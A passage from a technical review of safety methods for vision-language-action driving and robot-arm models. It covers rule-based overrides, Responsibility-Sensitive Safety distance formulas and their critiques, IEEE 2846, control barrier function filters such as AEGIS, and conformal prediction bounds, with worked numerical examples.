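Developers can also replace the language model's decision with one from ordinary software. In one test, hand-written rules for red lights and imminent collisions took over at 7,375 steps, and the trajectory followed them at all but three. That is impressive for a learned planner, but the steps add up to about six minutes of driving, and nobody has proved a limit on how often the planner can break a rule or how serious the result can be. The score on the ten routes fell slightly with the rules active, from 53.1 to 51.6, but the test measured whether the planner obeys rules, not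 whether these two rules are good.

### Rules that refer to time

Many traffic rules concern a sequence of events. At a stop sign, a driver must stop and may then go. SafeAuto's formula for the sign requires the car to stop or slow down at the present moment, so a car that has already stopped would have to wait for as long as the detector sees the sign. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic and can express the rule directly:

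$$\neg\text{CrossLine}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{HasStopped}.$$

The operator $\mathcal{U}$ means "until", so the car doesn't cross the line until it has stopped.

*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) accounts for time more loosely. Its system resembles SafeAuto, but its weighted rules cover the last four steps and include other road users, such as a cyclist who is getting closer. If the proposed action conflicts with the result of applying these rules, the software adds a description of the problem to the prompt and runs the model again. The paper compares the two systems on recorded accident scenes, using GPT-4o to judge whether the model's answer would have led to an accident. For the DriveLM model, the accident rate was 64.1% without a safeguard, 56.1% with SafeAuto and 35.6% with GuardAD. A version of GuardAD that looked back only one step still did better than SafeAuto, so part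 of the gain probably comes from the rules about other road users.

In a stricter variant of GuardAD, the software imposed a cautious action, such as stopping, after every detected conflict. The accident rate fell further, to 28.7%, but the score for handling the driving task dropped from 52.2 to 38.2, below the unprotected model's 42.4. GuardAD is also slow, taking 1.77 seconds per decision on a server. A car at 10 metres per second travels almost 18 metres in that time.

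### Should the rules be inside the model?

The main advantage of training on rules is that it can affect the car's behaviour well before an emergency. On icy roads, the imitation-trained model of Dagda and colleagues passed the speed check in only 43.6% of images, because the driver it had copied didn't slow down enough for ice. After rule-based training, it passed in every image. A component that steps in at the last moment can't restore the grip of a car that has entered an icy bend too fast. Training on rules also needs no separate planner, and a model that rarely breaks the rules leaves less for other safeguards to correct.

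Lawful exceptions are harder to handle. A driver may cross a double yellow line when construction signs direct traffic to the other side, and must drive through a red light if a police officer waves the car on. SafeAuto's translation step uses GPT-4o with instructions to ignore anything a driver merely "may" do. A soft rule can be overridden in such cases, but it may also be overridden when no exception applies. A hard rule needs every exception written into it, along with a reliable way to detect each one.

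Wrong facts affect both kinds of rule. *Commit2Drive* reports that in 95.7% of frames, the perception part of ORION, another driving VLA, correctly identified whether a red light applied to the car. In the other 4.3%, even a perfectly enforced rule would rely on a wrong fact. Such errors can also go unnoticed in testing. In Dagda and colleagues' work, the same vision-language model supplies the facts for training and for the final score, so if it misses a pedestrian, the priority check doesn't apply and the driving model loses no points for driving on.

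Finally, the written rules are often too vague to enforce. The Highway Code tells drivers to leave enough space to stop safely, so Dagda and colleagues had to choose the numbers. Their formula multiplies a base distance by only the largest of several factors. If a wet road doubled a base distance of 40 metres and fog multiplied it by 1.5, the required gap in wet fog would be 80 metres, the same as on a wet road in clear air. Multiplying by both factors would give 120 metres. Both are reasonable readings of the rule, but neither proves that the car can stop in time. A proof would have to derive the distance from stated limits on speed, reaction time and braking, as the safe-distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety do.

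## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: calculating a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for how much room a car must leave around itself and what it must do when it has less. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes a contract on its behaviour. The formulas therefore apply to a car driven by a VLA model as much as to any other, and can be used without analysing the network.

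RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. These rules interpret the "duty of care", the legal requirement to take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS defines "reasonable" mathematically, as a list of numerical limits on what other drivers will do.

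### The following distance

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at speed $v$ behind a lead car driving at $v_{\text{lead}}$, and the lead car suddenly brakes. RSS assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than $b_{\text{lead}}$. The ego vehicle takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at $a$ during that time. It then brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder.

During the response time the ego vehicle covers $v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v+a\rho$. A car braking at a constant rate $b$ from speed $w$ stops after $w^2/2b$. Adding the ego vehicle's two distances and subtracting the lead car's stopping distance gives the smallest safe gap:

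$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}\right\}.$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the ego vehicle has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the lead car brakes at 8 or less. In the worst case, the ego vehicle covers 10.4 metres before it brakes, reaches 21.5 metres per second, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The lead car could stop in as little as 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which takes about 2.2 seconds to cover at 20 metres per second.

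The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so a proof also has to rule out a collision before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this for the case where $b_{\text{own}}$ is smaller than $b_{\text{lead}}$. Once the two speeds are equal, the lead car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

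Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that this argument fails if the ego vehicle has the better brakes. Swapping the two braking values in the example gives a safe distance of zero, so the cars could drive bumper to bumper. But the ego vehicle would gain 2.4 metres on the lead car before its stronger brakes slowed it to the same speed. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

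### Distance to the side and the proper response

For cars side by side, the worst case is that both swerve towards each other during the response time and only then stop their sideways movement. If a car is moving sideways at speed $v$, with sideways limits $a$ for acceleration and $b$ for braking, it can travel

$$D(v)=v\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}.$$

The safe lateral gap is $m+D(v_1)+D(v_2)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are each car's sideways speed towards the other and $m$ is a small allowance, since no car holds its sideways position exactly. For example, suppose a neighbouring car drifts towards the ego vehicle at 0.5 metres per second while the ego vehicle goes straight. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, both limits at 1 metre per second squared and an allowance of 10 centimetres, the gap must be about 1.2 metres.

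Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both too small. The required reaction, called the proper response, depends on which gap became too small last. A car following another in the same lane has no sideways gap, so it must brake when the following distance drops below $d_{\min}$. It may take up to the response time to react, and must then brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Cars driving side by side must instead stop moving towards each other. If another driver doesn't respond properly, the ego vehicle must also take evasive action if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

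### Why no collision follows

The proof is by induction over time. Two cars that start at a safe distance can't collide before the situation becomes dangerous. When it does, the gap has only just fallen to $d_{\min}$, which is by definition large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, which must stay stopped while the situation remains dangerous. The same argument applies each time the situation becomes dangerous again, so the cars never collide.

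The ego vehicle can do the calculation separately for each other car on the road. Each result is an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, forwards or sideways, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules to make this possible. If a car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

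Therefore, if every car on a multi-lane road follows the RSS rules, no two cars collide. The longitudinal rule for following another car requires less cooperation. It guarantees that the ego vehicle never hits the car ahead as long as that car doesn't brake harder than $b_{\text{lead}}$ or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and derives Python code from the verified model so that the proof still holds for the code.

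Verifying the image-based braking networks took hundreds of GPU-hours, but this proof fits on a page because it starts from the gap and the speeds instead of a camera image. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the first rule can't be guaranteed if the perception system misses the car ahead. Overestimating the gap by 5 metres also leaves the car 5 metres too close.

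### Avoiding blame or avoiding crashes

Some critics suspected that RSS was a way to protect manufacturers from liability, and one of the original paper's examples shows why. A pedestrian is standing at a crossing with a red light, and an approaching car has a green one. RSS allows the car to drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible under RSS, so a fatal crash can be consistent with the rules.

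Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that the liability charge was a misunderstanding. Under RSS, right of way never entitles the car to hit someone it could avoid, and the car may even cross a solid line to avoid a collision. But it may not avoid one crash by causing a second, supposedly milder one, because its software could misjudge the severity (there might be a baby in the back seat of the other car). Shashua challenged critics to find a crash where RSS and common sense disagree about blame. By Shashua's account, all 37 scenarios in a US government study of 6 million crashes fitted the model.

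This is a reasonable answer to the charge about blame, but it leaves open how many people would still die in crashes that aren't the car's fault. That number depends on how often road users act outside the chosen limits. Mobileye has since given RSS a narrower role. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation* (2025), the company uses RSS against planning errors and other methods for problems such as hardware failures and software bugs.

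### Slippery roads and fixed numbers

A slippery road might halve both braking values in the car-following example. The ego vehicle would then need 115.6 metres to brake to a stop and the lead car 50, so the safe gap would grow from 43 metres to 76. If only the ego vehicle were on the slippery part, the gap would have to be 101 metres.

A car that keeps the dry-road gap of 43 metres when both cars are on the slippery surface can follow its formula exactly and still hit the stopped lead car at about 11 metres per second. Keeping 76 metres in all weathers leaves almost four seconds of empty road ahead, which other drivers will keep moving into. Koopman and colleagues object to fixed parameters in general because values that are safe in the worst conditions make the car obstructive in ordinary ones. For two cars at 25 metres per second, the safe distances in their table range from 1.4 to 727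 metres, depending on how hard each car brakes. A car that can brake at 0.6 g or more (g being the acceleration of gravity) needs 40.5 metres behind one that brakes at up to 1 g. If ice cuts its own braking to 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres.

The numbers can be wrong for reasons other than weather. The ego vehicle's brakes may be worn or overheated. The lead car may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. It may also have better grip, because it is driving in cleared wheel tracks while the ego vehicle is on ice slightly beside them. Koopman and colleagues also list slippery spilled cargo, such as slime eels.

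Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this in the original paper, writing that the parameters can differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and that regulators should set them. They also explain why extreme values don't help. With no limit on the lead car's braking, the ego vehicle has to treat every moving car as stationary, which in the example means a gap of 68 metres on a dry road.

So the two papers agree that the numbers should vary, and the difficulty is knowing which ones apply. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions a car is designed for into many small regions, such as "flat, dry road" or "steep hill with ice", each with its own worst-case numbers. Within a region, the RSS proof holds. All the uncertainty then lies in whether the car has selected the right region. (Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, funded this work and employed Weast, so the criticism didn't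 come from a competitor.)

### What IEEE 2846 leaves open

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account in a set of common situations. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) reports that Weast was chosen to lead the working group and that Intel was to contribute RSS as a starting point. The finished standard doesn't require RSS. For a car following another, the overview in IEEE (2022) shows only one requirement, that the model include a maximum for the lead car's braking.

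The overview gives no value for that maximum. It cites a German regulation that allows developers to assume at most 10 metres per second squared, which would raise the gap in the dry-road example from 43 to 48 metres. Otherwise the assumptions have to be "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. A wide range of values could meet that definition. Pedestrian studies collected by IEEE, for example, report speeds from an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 for someone running. In 2024 IEEE added guidance on choosing values, and *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives some from traffic recordings.

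IEEE's working group says that the standard doesn't cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, add that it prescribes neither a conformity test nor any behaviour for the ego vehicle, and doesn't ensure that conforming cars are safe together. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that lead cars brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, and another builds cars that brake at 8. Both have considered the braking limit, as the standard requires. But the first manufacturer's car would keep a distance of 35 metres when it needs 43, and could hit the second manufacturer's car at about 8 metres per second. The no-collision result for RSS requires everyone to use compatible numbers, which the standard can't ensure because it doesn't set any.

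### VLM-CASE: letting a language model choose the numbers

In VLM-CASE, Yang and colleagues derive the numbers from labels that their vision-language model gives the scene every 2 seconds. A table converts the road surface label (dry, wet or snow) into a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The software averages scores for the weather, time of day and lighting labels into a visibility score $o$ between 0 and 1.

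These two numbers set limits for the controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again, 20 times a second. One limit concerns grip, which braking and cornering have to share:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}\le \mu g,$$

where $a_x$ is the lengthwise and $a_y$ the sideways acceleration. On snow the total is about 2 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres per hour, a bend with a radius of 98 metres uses all of it and leaves nothing for braking, so the controller has to slow down before the bend. A second limit keeps the car far enough from the lane edges to stop any sideways drift in time.

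The remaining limit is the RSS following distance, with $b_{\text{own}}=\mu g$ unless the brakes are weaker. Yang and colleagues add a margin of $(d_0+\tau v)(1-o)^\alpha$ to this distance, where $d_0$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are constants, so the gap grows as visibility gets worse. The lead car's assumed braking doesn't change with the label, which is cautious because the lead car may have better grip. With the numbers from the earlier example and perfect visibility, the required gap is 15 metres on a dry road, 44 on a wet one and 103 on snow.

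Yang and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator, in 66 scenarios with three runs each. The hardest group had a lead car that braked sharply to a stop. A run counted as a success if the ego vehicle stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance. Each percentage below comes from 18 runs:

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 100% | 50% | 5.6% |
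| Language model adjusts speed, gap and priorities | 100% | 77.8% | 50% |
| Limits fixed for a dry road and clear view | 100% | 94.4% | 50% |
| Labels change friction only | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Labels change visibility only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| VLM-CASE, labels change both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adapting to friction clearly helps. With dry-road limits, half of the runs on snow failed, mostly because the car slid out of its lane rather than because it hit the car ahead. In a separate test on snow without a lead car, the controller with fixed limits completed 6 of 18 runs, while VLM-CASE completed all 18 but drove more slowly.

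The evidence for adapting to visibility is weaker, since the difference between 94.4% and 100% is a single run. Adapting did make the car more cautious behind a lead car at constant speed, where the average gap grew from 24 metres on a clear day to 48 on an unlit night. However, every controller completed all the runs in that test.

### When the label is wrong or late

When a language model chooses the friction value, the RSS argument still applies if the road offers at least the grip that the label implies, the lead car brakes within its limit, the measurements are right and the car already has enough room. The argument doesn't prove that the label is right, which has to be estimated statistically. The design limits the harm the language model can do, because it can't command a swerve and can only choose among three friction values and a range of visibility scores. But there is no label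 for ice, which can offer far less grip than the 0.2 the system assumes for snow.

Yang and colleagues didn't test wrong or late labels. They trained the language model on 8,448 simulated images, and it identified the road surface correctly in 99.4% of 1,056 other images from the same simulator. At one label every 2 seconds, an error rate of 0.57% means about ten wrong labels per hour. These errors would probably cluster, for example on a road with a thin cover of snow, and only those that overstate the grip are directly dangerous.

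Suppose the model classifies a snowy road as dry, and the ego vehicle follows 15 metres behind another car at a steady 20 metres per second. If the lead car brakes on the same snow, the ego vehicle can still stop in time, because both cars need about 100 metres to stop. This may be why the controller with fixed limits so rarely hit the car ahead in the trials. If the lead car has already reached cleared asphalt and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle hits it with a speed difference of roughly 50 kilometres per hour. If the model instead classifies a dry road as snowy, the required gap immediately becomes 103 metres, and the ego vehicle's sudden braking may surprise the driver behind.

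A correct label can also come too late. The language model takes 1.2 seconds to answer, so if the surface changes just after one image, the new label may arrive 3.2 seconds later. By then, a car moving at 20 metres per second has travelled 64 metres. The camera can show a change in the surface ahead on an open road, but not snow that starts just round a bend.

The proof doesn't hold across a label change, even if the new label arrives at the right moment, because the induction assumes that the gap has only just fallen to $d_{\min}$ when the car starts to respond. When the label changes from "dry" to "snow", $d_{\min}$ jumps from 15 metres to 103, so a car that was following at the old minimum is now 88 metres too close. No action can correct that within one control step, so for a while no action satisfies the limit as Yang and colleagues define it, and they don't prove that the controller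 can always find one that does. If the lead car continues at 20 metres per second, the ego vehicle needs about four seconds of braking as hard as the snow allows to get back to a safe gap.

A developer could reduce these risks by having the software tighten the limits as soon as one label suggests poor grip and relax them only after many labels agree. Koopman and colleagues suggest tightening the limits early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The car can also measure grip from how its tyres behave, but only once it is on the slippery surface. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) treats friction as an unknown with a mean and a variance, and updates both with each measurement. The car then doesn't depend on a single label being right, but its certificate only bounds the probability of staying safe.

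## Control barrier functions: correcting an unsafe command

A control barrier function turns a safety requirement into a limit on the next command. A safety filter, the software that enforces this limit, sits between the driving model and the vehicle. It passes on every command within the limit and replaces any other with the nearest allowed command. Like the RSS formulas, it requires no analysis of the network. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) set out the method in roughly its current form, with cars as an intended use.

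### Braking for a stopped obstacle

The barrier function $h$ measures a safety margin that must not fall below zero. For a car at speed $v$, a stopped obstacle at distance $D$ and available braking $b$, a natural choice is

$$h = D-\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. The filter doesn't wait until this margin has gone. It limits how fast the margin may shrink:

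$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h.$$

The developer chooses the rate $\alpha$. The margin $h$ may shrink quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of shrinking approaches zero as $h$ does. Therefore $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a margin that starts positive stays positive.

To get a limit on the command, note that $D$ falls at speed $v$ and that $v$ changes at the commanded acceleration $a$. Hence $dh/dt=-v-va/b$, and the condition becomes

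$$a\ \le\ b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

Take an obstacle 50 metres away, a speed of 20 metres per second, braking of up to 6 metres per second squared and a rate of 0.5 per second. The stopping distance is 33.3 metres, so $h$ is 16.7 metres and the acceleration must be at most −3.5 metres per second squared. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_a\ (a-a_{\text{model}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\le -3.5.$$

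If the model commands an acceleration of 1, the filter changes it to −3.5, but it leaves a command to brake at 5 unchanged. Including steering adds variables and limits, but the problem is still a quadratic program, which a computer solves quickly.

If the model keeps commanding acceleration, the required braking rises to about 4.5 metres per second squared within three seconds, then eases off as the car slows down. It can never exceed 6, because the limit is −6 when $h$ is zero. This property is part of the definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), where $h$ counts as a control barrier function only if every state has a permitted command that satisfies the condition.

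The rate $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. At 20 metres per second, the filter prevents further acceleration from 73 metres away with a rate of 0.5, but only from 43 metres away with a rate of 2. Both rates are safe if the inputs are right, but with the higher rate the filter brakes later and harder, which leaves less room for error.

A filter on the final acceleration command also corrects the tracking controller's mistakes, such as the Bench2Drive controller's failure to brake for small reductions in speed.

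### The estimated state and the true one

Suppose the perception software puts the obstacle at 50 metres when it is really at 45. The correct limit is −4.25 metres per second squared, but the filter still accepts −3.5. If the software never detects the obstacle, the filter has no $D$, so it imposes no limit and passes on a command to accelerate.

An error in $b$ has a similar effect. If a wet road allows braking of only 4 metres per second squared, the true margin at 50 metres is zero and the car must brake fully at once. A filter that uses $b = 6$ initially commands braking of only 3.5 metres per second squared, and the car hits the obstacle at about 2.6 metres per second.

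Errors with a known bound are fairly easy to handle. If the measured distance may be up to 5 metres too long, the filter can subtract 5 metres from every measurement. A reading of 50 metres then gives the correct limit of −4.25. If the brakes take a fifth of a second to respond, the filter can subtract the 4 metres the car travels in that time. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) is part of a line of work that builds such errors into the barrier condition.

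*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system whose motion is disturbed stays in a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. Suppose a downhill slope adds 0.5 metres per second squared to every command. At up to 20 metres per second, the margin then shrinks faster than the filter calculates, by at most 20 × 0.5 / 6, or 1.7 metres per second. With a rate of 0.5, $h$ can fall to 1.7 / 0.5, or 3.3 metres below zero, provided that the brakes can deliver a little more than 6 metres per second squared when the condition requires it. Adding 3.3 metres to the margin therefore compensates for the slope. A larger margin can't compensate in the same way for an obstacle that the cameras missed, because that error has no bound.

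### Actuator limits and conflicting constraints

An unsuitable barrier function can leave the filter without a solution even when the inputs are exact. Consider the simplest choice, $h=D-2$, which just keeps the car 2 metres from the obstacle. Its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition places no limit on the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out this problem and refers to high-order barrier functions as a remedy. These apply the condition twice, the second time to the quantity $dh/dt+\alpha h$. With a rate of 0.5 both times, the limit becomes

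$$a\ \le\ 0.25\,(D-2)-v,$$

which is −8 metres per second squared in the example. The brakes can deliver only 6, so no command satisfies the condition. Yet the car isn't in danger, since steady braking at 4.2 would stop it 2 metres short of the obstacle.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for systems with linear equations that identify a region of states in which the filter always has a solution within the actuator limits. These equations fit a car braking in a straight line, but not one whose tyres are close to sliding.

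Several barriers can also conflict. A filter that protects the gap to a lorry close behind might forbid braking harder than 2 metres per second squared while the obstacle ahead requires 3.5. Cornering adds another conflict because it shares the tyres' grip with braking. If a bend uses 4 of the available 6 metres per second squared, about 4.5 are left for braking, and the margin in the example drops from 16.7 metres to 5.3.

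One remedy is to design all the limits together before the car drives. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2024) does this and includes actuator limits, although its case study is a power converter. For connected cars, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses "recursively feasible" barriers, meaning that a solution at one step ensures a solution at the next. A simpler option is to rank the constraints and relax the less important one when they conflict, but the car may then violate the relaxed constraint.

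A filter that always has a solution may still leave the car stuck or swinging back and forth. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses three such outcomes: unintended resting points, unbounded motion and endless cycles. The car in the example reaches an unintended resting point, the mildest of the three, if the obstacle is a parked van and the model only ever commands "forward". The filter brings the car almost to a halt behind the van, where it stays. The constraint holds, but stability does not, because the car never returns to its intended motion. The 2016 work on quadratic programs therefore combines the barrier condition with a Lyapunov condition that steers the system towards its goal.

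### AEGIS: a filter for robot arms

Barrier filters have worked on fast, full-size vehicles. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one that ran on an F-16 test jet, although the paper leaves avoiding other aircraft to future work. A filter for a VLA model has to rely on cameras to detect obstacles, which introduces the errors described above.

AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* introduced in December 2025, was the first to combine barrier functions with a VLA model, according to its developers. They tested it only on robot arms. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply 3D points on its surface. The software removes outliers and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points. Another ellipsoid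 encloses the gripper, and $h$ is the distance between the two. The optimisation takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

The developers tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, which they made by adding obstacles to simulated household tasks. It has 32 scenarios with 50 runs each. When the gripper could move but not rotate, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 18.7% to 77.9% and the share of completed tasks from 50.9% to 68.1%. Completion rose because the unfiltered arm often knocked something over and couldn't continue. With rotation allowed, 68.9% of runs were collision-free.

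The accompanying theorem guarantees that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software has picked the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. A fifth to a third of the runs still had a collision. The developers trace most of the collisions to objects that the software misidentified or located incorrectly, and to outlier removal, which discards the farthest 20% of the points, some of which may belong to the object. Other parts of the arm, which the barrier doesn't cover, also hit things. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses that problem.

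A car would be easier to handle in one respect, because a single box encloses the whole vehicle, but harder in most others. AEGIS tracks one stationary object, while a street contains many moving obstacles. The depth cameras in these tests also captured a tabletop at close range.

### Correcting the plan while the model generates it

The safe command nearest to the model's own isn't always a good one. In the AEGIS tests, the filter sometimes pushed the arm to heights that rarely occur in the training data, and the model didn't recover. The method in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) generates one route to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, scores both, and adds a soft preference for the better one to the optimisation. The barrier remains a hard constraint. In their tests, 69.1% of runs were collision-free, compared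 with 64.7% for AEGIS, and 49.7% were both safe and successful, compared with 47.2%. With about 320 runs per method, the second difference is only eight runs and could easily be chance.

Another approach is to apply the barrier while the model is still generating its motion. The robot model in these tests, π0.5, uses flow matching, as Alpamayo does, and generates a sequence of ten actions in ten steps. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, step in after each of those steps. Their software works out where the unfinished sequence would take the gripper and checks the margin $B_j$ at every future position $j$:

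$$B_j\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}.$$

This is the discrete-time barrier condition, where $\gamma$ is the largest fraction of the margin that one step may use up. If a position fails the check, the software makes the smallest correction that fixes the whole sequence. The network continues from the corrected sequence and can adapt the rest of the motion to it.

| Method and test | No collision | Task completed |
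|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter (*VLSA*, no rotation) | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| AEGIS (*VLSA*, no rotation) | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| AEGIS (*VLSA*, with rotation) | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| AEGIS (run by Park and colleagues) | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| AEGIS with a route (Park and colleagues) | 69.1% | 65.0% |
| Correction during generation (English and colleagues) | 82.8% | 81.6% |

The gain in completed tasks was largest on long tasks, where the rate rose from 43.8% with AEGIS to 76.8% with the new method. However, the comparison favors the new method. It received exact obstacle positions from the simulator, whereas the AEGIS results that English and colleagues list are identical to those in *VLSA*, where AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras. Even with exact positions, 17% of the new method's runs had a collision. The barrier covered only the gripper, and the ellipsoid was sometimes too small.

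*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* reports a similar method on a small physical robot arm. The arm had to stay above a plane and outside a sphere, both defined in advance. It did so in every trial with the new method, in 68% of trials with a filter on the finished command, and in 15% without a filter. If a third of the project's just over 150 trials used the new method, a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The proof covers "denoising time", meaning that once a sequence of actions is within the limits, it stays within them for the remaining generation steps. Whether the arm itself stays within its limits depends on how well it follows the sequence.

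#### The same idea in driving

*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the paths of diffusion planners for cars, though not of a VLA model. A separate network estimates how far each planned point would lie inside another road user. At each generation step, the software shifts the path to reduce this overlap. On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, one planner's success rate rose from 58.2% to 74.1%. The success rate of BridgeDrive, a stronger planner, rose from 75.0% to 76.4% in the main test but averaged only 75.2% over repeated runs.

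The paper proves that the final path is safe with probability 1, but only for an idealised process in which the strength of the correction grows without limit. Qiu and colleagues state that the proof doesn't extend to the learned network or to a finite number of steps. The design limits the method further, because it looks only half a second ahead and changes the shape of the path but not the target speed. At 20 metres per second, half a second is 10 metres, so the obstacle 50 metres away would have no effect until it was too late to stop.

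Instead of using a barrier function, *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) trains a diffusion planner with penalties for leaving the road, coming close to others and moving abruptly. During driving, the software takes the planner's preferred path and creates variants with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions. It then adds the planner's second and third choices and picks the safest path. On 12,146 recorded scenes, the number of plans that scored zero, mostly for collisions or leaving the road, fell from 653 to 340.

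This is a large improvement from a simple method, but 2.8% of the plans still failed, and the software picks the best candidate even if all of them are unsafe. The variants also stay close to the original. If the preferred plan is to continue at 20 metres per second for four seconds, a variant that is 5% slower covers 76 metres instead of 80, so the car would still hit an obstacle 50 metres ahead unless the second or third choice was to brake.

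### Conformal prediction: a statistical bound on the margin

Most obstacles on a road move, and nobody can predict exactly where they will be in three seconds. Conformal prediction accounts for this by measuring the errors in past predictions and subtracting an allowance for them. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) applies this method to recordings of 300 drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

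For each drive, a rule-based planner generates 15 candidate paths for the next four seconds. The software predicts the smallest gap that each path would leave to any other road user, then selects a path. The recording shows where everyone actually went, so the software can compute the real gap for the selected path and subtract it from the predicted one. The result is the error, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic. Chang and Ahmed sort the errors from 150 drives and, for a 90% guarantee, take the 136th smallest, $\hat q$. For a new drive, the certified gap is

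$$\text{predicted gap}-\hat q.$$

If the new drive comes from the same population as the other 150, its error is equally likely to take any of the 151 places in the ranking. So it has at least a 136/151 chance, just over 90%, of being among the lowest 136 and therefore no larger than $\hat q$. This guarantee holds however bad the predictions are, because worse predictions make $\hat q$ larger.

With a single prediction of how the others will move, $\hat q$ was 1.43 metres, so a predicted gap of 2 metres gave a certified gap of 57 centimetres. Only 69% of the selected paths had a certified gap of zero or more. When the software instead averaged the worst 10% of many predicted futures, $\hat q$ fell to 3 centimetres and the share rose to 87%. On the other 150 drives, the certified gap was correct 93% to 97% of the time.

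The 90% figure applies to drives picked at random from the same mixture, not to the difficult ones separately, so nearly all the failures could occur at busy junctions. In three of the 150 test drives (2%), the certificate ruled out contact, but the selected path would have overlapped with another road user.

Changed conditions break the guarantee because the new drive no longer belongs to the population that produced the errors. A new city, snow, a new camera or an updated planner could all have this effect. With single predictions, $\hat q$ was 0.15 metres for Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres for Singapore, so a car calibrated in Pittsburgh and driven in Singapore would subtract far too little, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it. Chang and Ahmed caution that a few large errors among 50 Singapore drives caused the difference, so it is weak evidence about the cities themselves.

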